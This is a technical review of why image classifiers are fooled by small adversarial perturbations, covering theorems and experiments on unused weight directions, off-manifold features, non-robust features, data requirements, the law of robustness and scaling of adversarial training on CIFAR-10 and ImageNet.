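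Researchers had already proved similar results for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. An earlier theorem for convolutional networks gave a larger perturbation and didn't show how to find it. The new theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how their widths change, and a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant, so it can't be used to predict a particular distance for a CIFAR-10 network.

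An untrained network labels images no better than chance, so the theorem concerns changes of prediction rather than errors. It shows that small perturbations can change a prediction without overfitting or any other influence from the training data. It does not show whether they still can after training.

### Weights that training does not reach

Melamed and colleagues identified a case in which training leaves part of the starting weights unchanged. Each training step adds a combination of the training images to a hidden unit's weights. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its value is always 0, so every step adds 0 to its weight. The weight keeps its random starting value, and an attacker can exploit it by brightening the pixel. The same is true of any combination of pixel values that totals zero in every training image.

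Their theorems cover networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in which only the first layer of weights is trained. The training images lie in a flat subspace, which leaves u of the d dimensions unused. Let h be the number of hidden units and a the number that are active, meaning that their input is not negative. With standard starting weights, the part of the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

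√(a·u / (2h·d))

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−u/16). If MNIST is reduced to the 153 dimensions that hold 95% of its variance, u is 631. With half the units active, the gradient is at least 0.45, so a short movement in the right unused direction changes the score by at least 0.45 per unit of distance.

A large gradient at one point does not prove that the label will change. Another theorem therefore guarantees a perturbation in the unused directions that does change it, with a length of at most

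8√2 × |score| × (h/b) × √(d/u),

where b is the number of active units that push the score towards the other label. The direction of the perturbation is the same for every image, and only its length differs.

This guarantee is useless for images as small as MNIST's. It requires u to be at least 32(h − 1)ln(h²d), which allows only three hidden units when d is 784. With three units, one of which pushes the score in the opposite direction, the limit is about 38 times the score, but no MNIST image has a length above 28. The theorem is informative for much larger inputs, because the length of an image grows as √d while the score of the training images closest to the boundary grows far more slowly. Melamed and colleagues describe the restriction on hidden units as a limitation of their proof.

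The explanation also implies that making the leftover weights smaller would help. Starting with smaller random weights proportionally reduces the gradient in the unused directions. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, has a similar effect. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.001, each step multiplies the leftover weights by 0.9999, which reduces them to less than 1% of their starting size after 50,000 steps.

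Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They trained a three-layer network and attacked 200 digits. Smaller starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for attacks in the unused directions and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions.

### Clues outside the main directions

Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights stop mattering if training continues long enough, because the weights in the used directions keep growing while the leftover ones stay fixed and become a negligible share of the total. They accept that leftover weights matter in practice, since training always stops, but look for a cause that would remain however long training continued.

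In this model, the images form k clusters, each with one of two labels. The images in a cluster vary in q dimensions, and each cluster also has its own random offset across all d dimensions, with standard deviation τ per value. All images in a cluster share the same offset, so it reliably indicates their label. A network trained to convergence uses the offset, and an attacker can therefore change the network's prediction by altering it, without changing the q dimensions that contain the main signal.

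Haldar and colleagues call a perturbation off-manifold if it leaves the q dimensions and on-manifold if it stays within them. Let g = d − q be the gap between the two dimensions, and let c be the share of clusters with the less common label. Ignoring constants, their theorem limits the ℓ2 lengths needed to

- q / (cτ√(kg)) for an off-manifold perturbation, and
- √q / (c√(k(2 + τ²))) for an on-manifold one.

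For a fixed τ, the off-manifold limit falls as the gap grows. However, the theorem assumes that τ² is at most of order q/d, so τ must shrink as images get larger. At the largest allowed τ, the off-manifold limit levels out at about √q/(c√k), the same order as the on-manifold limit. A smaller τ raises the off-manifold limit. The theorem therefore does not show that off-manifold perturbations are shorter in ℓ2 norm, and Haldar and colleagues say the on-manifold ones may be slightly shorter.

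The ℓ∞ limit for off-manifold perturbations goes to zero as the gap grows. This is partly because a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length changes each value less when it is spread over more values. In the simulations, the ℓ∞ size of on-manifold perturbations also approached zero, because the simulated signal was spread over all the values.

The simulations support the general idea. With q fixed at 100, unrestricted attacks moved increasingly off the manifold as d grew. With d fixed at 2,000, networks became more robust as q rose. Smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly, which fits the offsets being the cause rather than leftover weights.

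Haldar and colleagues also added a plain grey border to MNIST digits, which increases the number of pixels without changing any distance between images. A border three pixels wide raises d from 784 to 1,156. As the border widened, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network fell, then levelled out. The border is identical in every image, so unlike the offsets in the theorem, it contains no information about the label. The network can still use it as a constant input, which an attacker can then alter.

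They varied the gap between the number of pixel values and the intrinsic dimension by changing the resolution of ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches. From 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels, the number of values grew 25-fold, but the nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. Networks trained at each size reached about 99% accuracy, and those for larger images were more vulnerable at the same ℓ∞ budget. This agrees with Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' results on food photographs. However, raising the resolution does more than add unused dimensions. For example, a larger image can contain fine texture that a network learns to rely on.

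### Errors among ordinary images

Unused directions cannot explain every nearby error. A misclassified test photograph is an error on the manifold, and some correctly classified photographs must lie close to such errors. Melamed and colleagues also succeeded with attacks confined to the 32 used dimensions, and shrinking the leftover weights did nothing to prevent these attacks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise the same objection in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They cite *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019), which found adversarial examples on the manifold as well. This fits poorly with the account of Haldar and colleagues, who expect a network's boundary to match the true one on the manifold, so that a perturbation that fools the network there would tend to mislead people too.

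### The images that a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the dimension of the classifier's own categories. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. Most of these images look nothing like photographs.

To sample the perceptual manifold for "cat", the researchers start with an image of uniformly random pixel values. They repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", clip the values to the range from 0 to 1, and stop when the probability passes 90%. They repeat this from up to a million starting images and measure the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways.

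The participation ratio is based on the variances λ of the samples along independent directions:

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, which is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by comparing the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In q dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−q). The second distance is therefore more than 10% longer in 15% of cases when q is 20, but almost never when q is 500. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

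| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Perceptual manifold, ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Perceptual manifold, most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The ordinary network is 94.78% accurate without an attack and 0% accurate at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the set of images the network assigns to a class fills so much of image space that every image must lie close to it.

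They illustrate this with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of dimension q placed at random in the cube of possible images. The squared difference between a random image and the ellipsoid's centre averages 1/6 per dimension. The ellipsoid extends in only q dimensions, so the other d − q contribute their full amount. The expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is about

(d − q)/6 + max(0, √(q/6) − R)²,

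where R is the root-mean-square radius. For CIFAR-10 and a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, this is about 509, or a distance of 22.6. Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50 for an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The formula itself gives about 11 with the radii they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a perfect ball.

The calculation does not explain why adversarial perturbations are tiny. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, 14 times the RobustBench ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The calculation also places the ellipsoid at random, whereas training determines where a network's categories lie relative to real photographs.

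### What the dimension figures measure

The measured participation ratio of 3,060 results largely from the sampling method. The search begins with random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. A small change is enough to make an ordinary network confidently label the noise a cat, so the samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063.

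The result means that an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat lies close to almost any noise image. This closeness is the network's fragility, measured from noise instead of from photographs, so it cannot be the cause of that fragility. Results for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, fit this interpretation. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and Salvatore and colleagues could not statistically distinguish it from the ratio for a string of meaningless letters.

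Strictly speaking, a perceptual manifold always has the full dimension of image space. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixel values, so if it gives an image a probability of 95%, it also gives more than 90% to every image within some small distance. People also still see a cat in a photograph after slight noise is added to every pixel, so the set of images they accept as cats has all 3,072 dimensions too. The figures of 10 and 20 describe the photographs in the dataset, a much smaller set.

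Differences between networks are more informative than the comparison with photographs. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy varied widely. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and the search moved farther from the initial noise to reach them. Across these networks, the squared distance rose with robust accuracy from nearly zero to about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random images. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but nearly the same ranking of networks. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

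In the most robust networks, a few samples looked like the right animal. One network, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. This is good evidence that robust networks respond to image structure that people also recognise.

However, the test itself partly produces the correlation between dimension and distance. If a network is robust, the search has to change the noise substantially, and the samples are no longer spread evenly over all dimensions. The 90% threshold widens the difference because it is higher than the probability robust networks usually give real photographs. They give correctly classified test photographs only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give them at least 95%.

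Moderate robustness also doesn't require a low dimension. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet the participation ratio for its frog class was 3,016. Sampling failed for two network-class combinations, and Salvatore and colleagues left out networks that hide their gradients, which would have made the search much slower. Nobody had trained any of the networks specifically to have lower-dimensional categories, so the test cannot show whether such training would make a network more robust.

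## How training data, learned features and model size affect the fooling distance

The natural noise level σ_k is a property of the images, so it is the same for every network trained on CIFAR-10. But robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 ranges from 0% for an ordinary network to about 75% for the best defended one. Much of this variation depends on which patterns a network learns, how many examples it sees and how many parameters it has.

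### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial perturbations work by changing such patterns. They call a pattern a useful feature if it correlates with the label, and a robust feature if that correlation holds under every perturbation within the allowed size. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

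To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels look wrong. For example, they took a photograph of a dog and chose another class, such as cat. They then added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the photograph as a cat, and labeled the result "cat", although people still see a dog. After changing the whole training set this way, they trained a new network on it and measured its accuracy on ordinary test photographs with correct labels.

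One version assigned each new label at random, and the other used a fixed rule that, for example, relabeled every dog as a "cat".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learns what dogs look like will label dogs in the test set as cats. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned enough from the faint perturbations to outweigh visible patterns that pointed to the wrong class. With random labels, a perturbation might add a slight visible trace of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Gabriel Goh, who measured this effect and found that it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

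In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each image, they started from an unrelated photograph and changed it until it produced the same response as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. The new image should contain mainly the features that this network uses. Ordinary training on the new images produced a classifier with good accuracy and some robustness. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

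### Why an accurate classifier uses them

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two Gaussian classes, where the most accurate classifier weights each direction by the class separation divided by the variance. Suppose the class averages are at +1 and −1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and at +0.05 and −0.05 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses only the first direction is right 97.7% of the time, and its boundary is 1 away from each class average. The most accurate classifier uses both directions and is right 99.93% of the time, but its boundary is 0.08 away from each average, even though σ_k is 0.5 in both cases.

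The boundary has tilted towards a narrow direction, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, where the strongest tilt came from fitting individual training images. In this model, however, the tilt improves accuracy on new images, so collecting more data would not remove it. Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training in this model overestimates the variation along narrow directions, which reduces their weight.

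This account also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since both are likely to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed-rule labels. The designs that scored higher on ordinary test images were easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

Some adversarial perturbations do not depend on such a pattern. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer between networks and found that training on them did not produce a good classifier. Removing every non-robust feature might therefore still leave misclassified images close to ordinary ones.

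### Disputes about what the features are

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help only with supervised learning, which uses labelled images. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the image-matching method of Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained networks on each version using supervised learning and three methods that need no labels: recognising two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

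The lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust version and 0.31 for the non-robust one. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training, much like a meaningless mark planted in every image of a class.

The comparison with a planted mark is overstated, because the features that Ilyas and colleagues found help classify untouched test images, and a planted mark would not. The fooling distance of a supervised classifier depends on the features it learns from supervised training, even if other training methods don't use them. Another finding by Li and colleagues is more damaging, because it weakens the evidence from the experiment that removed non-robust features. Under AutoAttack, classifiers trained on the robust version of the images had only limited robustness in the ℓ∞ norm.

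Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute adversarial fragility to the classifier instead of the data in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. Their central example has d classes in d dimensions, with one training point per class. Each point's coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. Two points are typically √(2d) apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest training point withstands perturbations up to about half that distance, or 39 when d = 3,072.

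They compare it with a linear network that gives each class a score of 1 at its own point and 0 at all the others. Because the score must be 0 at the other d − 1 points, it can depend only on the direction perpendicular to all of them. A random point typically extends only about 1 unit in that direction, although its total length is about 55. An attacker can therefore change the label with a perturbation whose length does not grow with d. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression and suggest that a non-robust feature may be a small part of a robust one.

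If this is the cause, the angle between the network's gradient and the direction of the nearest image in another class should predict how fragile the network is. Gao and colleagues tested this on five 7s from MNIST. They erased part of each 7 until the network classified it as a 1, and took half the length of that change as the largest perturbation an ideal classifier could withstand. They predicted from the cosines of the angles that the network would withstand between 22% and 33% of this length, but it withstood between 25% and 82%. A second prediction, which followed the gradient along the whole path from the 7 to the 1, was within 10 percentage points of the measured value for four of the five digits.

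They also fooled an ImageNet network on four photographs of spaniels with perturbations about 5.8 long, which is 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. However, half that distance is not a realistic target for any classifier, because most of the distance between the photographs comes from differences in pose and background.

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial perturbations in small artificial models activate many overlapping features at once. The average overlap in ordinary models was about twice that in robust ones.

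This is compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. In the same kind of small model, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training discards some features, so the remaining features need to overlap less. On artificial data whose non-robust features were known, adversarial training discarded exactly those features. Neither result shows that large image networks behave the same way.

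### Robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 overfits badly. Their network withstood nearly all attacks on its training images but only 47% of those on test images. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%.

They explain this with two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, whose means are θ and −θ. θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. Each coordinate of an example has independent noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

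One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. If the example is x and its label is y (+1 or −1), the learner uses y·x as the weights, which equal θ plus noise. In the weighted sum for a new example, the θ parts add up to about d, while the noise mostly cancels and contributes about σ²√d. The classifier is therefore accurate as long as σ² is well below √d.

An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the weighted sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, where the noise does not cancel. When σ is large, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ, so the attack removes about 0.8εσd. This exceeds the d that the classifier relies on once ε is above 1.25/σ. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n and shrinks the attack's effect by the same factor. Withstanding a fixed ε therefore requires n of order ε²σ². When σ² is of order √d, the learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples instead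 of one.

The table shows this calculation for d = 3,072, σ = 4.8 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with every entry of θ equal to +1 or −1. The last row gives the distance from a class average to the boundary.

| Training examples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate without an attack | 0.9% | 1 in 2 million | below 1 in 10⁹ | below 1 in 10¹² |
| Error rate under attack | 99% | 40% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
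| ℓ2 distance to the boundary | 11.3 | 23.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 |

σ_k is 4.8 in every column, and only the amount of training data changes. After five examples the classifier almost never errs on its own, yet an attacker can still fool it 40% of the time. The distance would reach 55.4 with unlimited data.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that every learning method needs these extra training examples. In their proof, θ is random and z is the best estimate of θ from the training data. The attacker subtracts z from every +1 example and adds it to every −1 example. Given the training data, the two classes now have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time. The attack is allowed if no value in z is larger than ε in magnitude. When there are few training examples, all the values in z are close to zero, because a few noisy examples give little information about θ. The attack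 therefore works for n up to order ε²√d / log d.

The proof covers every method but gives little information about small cases. With the σ and budget from the table, the guaranteed minimum is less than one example. The √d factor describes how the requirement grows with dimension and does not imply that CIFAR-10 needs 55 times as many images.

The result also depends on the data distribution. In another model by Schmidt and colleagues, every input value is +1 or −1, and a classifier that thresholds its input can be robust after training on a single example. Consistent with this, adding a thresholding layer reduced the number of training images needed on MNIST but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

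Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found that reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### The law of robustness

The number of parameters also matters when a network fits its training labels very closely. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a relation between a model's size and its Lipschitz constant, which is the most its score can change per unit of distance. For a given score, a smaller constant guarantees a larger fooling distance.

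The noise in this theorem is label noise, which is unrelated to the pixels or to σ_k. Let v be the variance of the label given the image. If labels are +1 or −1 and 1% of them are flipped at random, v is about 0.04. A model that outputs the expected label for every image has a mean squared error of about 0.04 on the training set. To get clearly below that, a model must reproduce some of the flipped labels.

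Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training images with an error below v by some fixed amount. Bubeck and Sellke proved that its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on v and on how far below v the error is. The formula measures distance on a scale where a typical image has length 1. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, a model with as many parameters as images has a Lipschitz constant of order 55. Bringing the bound down to 1 takes nd parameters, or about 150 million.

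The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant has almost the same value on nearly all images. This assumption is closely related to the concentration in Dohmatob's theorem. It also holds for a mixture of several distributions that each satisfy it.

The proof starts from one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 or −1. Because the function is nearly constant, it can be close to +1 on many images or close to −1 on many images, but not both. It therefore comes close to at least one of the two values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²) on a random image, and it fits all n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. For at least one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges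 to the bound.

The Lipschitz constant describes the steepest place anywhere in image space, which may be far from any real image, so a large constant does not prove that the fooling distance is small. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data perfectly with an exponentially small average squared gradient. The law therefore rules out one kind of guarantee for small models, but a large model can still be fragile.

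### Comparing the law with real networks

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published results for adversarially trained MNIST networks of different sizes, and called the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and they guessed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so nd is roughly 10⁶ to 10⁷. In those results, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10⁶. The older rule of thumb, one parameter per training image, predicts on the order of 10⁴ parameters.

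The observed range overlaps the prediction, but the comparison relies on several guesses. The tenfold range in dimension makes a match easier, and Bubeck and Sellke had to use ordinary test error as a stand-in for label noise. The experiments measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the theorem concerns training error and Lipschitz constants in the ℓ2 norm. Robust MNIST networks also rely on thresholding, so the jump may occur at the size where a network can learn to threshold.

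For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust networks of the time. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that ImageNet classifiers may have been fragile partly because they were too small.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption that the data satisfy isoperimetry and required only that all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. The factor of d then disappears from the exponent in the proof, and the bound weakens to order √(n/p). About as many parameters as images might therefore be enough for a robust fit. In support, they note that researchers have robustly fitted CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with about 10⁶ parameters, and ImageNet's 10⁷ images with 10⁷ to 10⁸.

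Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figure is not enough to tell which of the two laws holds. It is far below the 1.5 × 10⁸ that Bubeck and Sellke's formula gives with all 3,072 dimensions, but close to the 1.3 × 10⁶ it gives with an intrinsic dimension of 26, which is near the top of Pope and colleagues' estimates.

Wu and colleagues also proved that, with n training examples in d dimensions, any model whose training error is below the label noise has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. They conclude that too much data can hurt robustness. The bound has no practical effect for CIFAR-10, where 50,000^(1/3,072) is about 1.004. With d = 26, it is still only about 1.5.

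### Memorised wrong labels

Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in the most widely used datasets are wrong. A network that memorises a cat image labelled "dog" misclassifies that image, and a cat image in the test set might be close enough to it for an attacker to produce the same error with a small perturbation.

The distances that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 limit how much memorisation can explain. Every test image differs by at least 0.220 in some pixel value from every training image with a different label, including those with wrong labels. The memorised image is therefore at least seven times the 8/255 budget away from the test image. Memorisation can create an error within that budget only if it makes the network mislabel images at least 0.189 away from the memorised one.

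Stopping training early can limit the distortion, because the law applies only to models that fit some of the noise in their training labels. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

### What adversarial training achieves

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much extra data and parameters improve robustness on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, made by image generators to resemble CIFAR-10. They fitted a formula for the loss with one term that shrinks as the network grows, one that shrinks with more images, and a remainder that depends on how realistic the images are.

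With realistic images, extra computing power helped most when it was used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Less realistic images helped less, so it was better to use more of the computing power to enlarge the network. The best network, trained on 300 million artificial images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, three percentage points above the previous record. Its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because finding a perturbation for every image makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

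Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. This prediction extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The slow growth in robust accuracy is better supported, because it appears in the networks they trained.

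Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would classify about 90% of the attacked test images correctly. On the remaining 10% or so, the perturbation had changed what the image appeared to show. In one case, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed a horse. A perfect score at 8/255 would therefore require the network to give some images a label that people reject.

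The human figure applies only to attacks on this network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations from attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily. Perturbations from attacks on an ordinary network usually look like faint noise, so people would probably classify those images more accurately.

Robust accuracy has risen little since. The highest CIFAR-10 figure in Bunzel's 2026 survey is the 75.28% already mentioned, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 network first on RobustBench. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, Bunzel lists MeanSparse Swin-L with an ordinary accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%. Of the 30 robust ImageNet networks in the survey, 29 used no extra training data, so the method that helped on CIFAR-10 remains largely untried on ImageNet.

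More robust networks are still less accurate, as one would expect if adversarial training discards useful features. Bunzel's undefended reference network for CIFAR-10 has an error rate of 0.56%, compared with 6.4% for the most robust one. The higher error rate lowers Dohmatob's critical value from 3.2σ_k to 2.3σ_k if errors are equally common in every class. Adversarial training thus increases the actual fooling distance but reduces the distance at which the theorem's limit begins to apply.

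### How far the fooling distance has moved

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 0% at a perturbation size of 8/255 (about 0.031), so every test image had a fooling distance no larger than this. The most robust network had a median fooling distance above 0.031, but testing at a single perturbation size does not show how far above.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at larger budgets for a much smaller network trained adversarially. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48%, barely better than guessing, at 32/255. If the most robust network's accuracy falls in the same proportions, its median fooling distance is about 13/255, or 0.05.

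Adversarial training raises the fooling distance to about 45 times the standard deviation of rounding error and about half of 0.106, the budget at which the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes begin to conflict.

The fooling distance still appears small compared with the variation among images. In the ℓ2 norm, the radius of 0.5 that the diffusion method certified for most CIFAR-10 images is about a sixteenth of the rough Gaussian estimate of σ. It is also below the smallest critical value consistent with the CIFAR-10 measurements at a 5% error rate, so Dohmatob's theorem does not rule out larger fooling distances.
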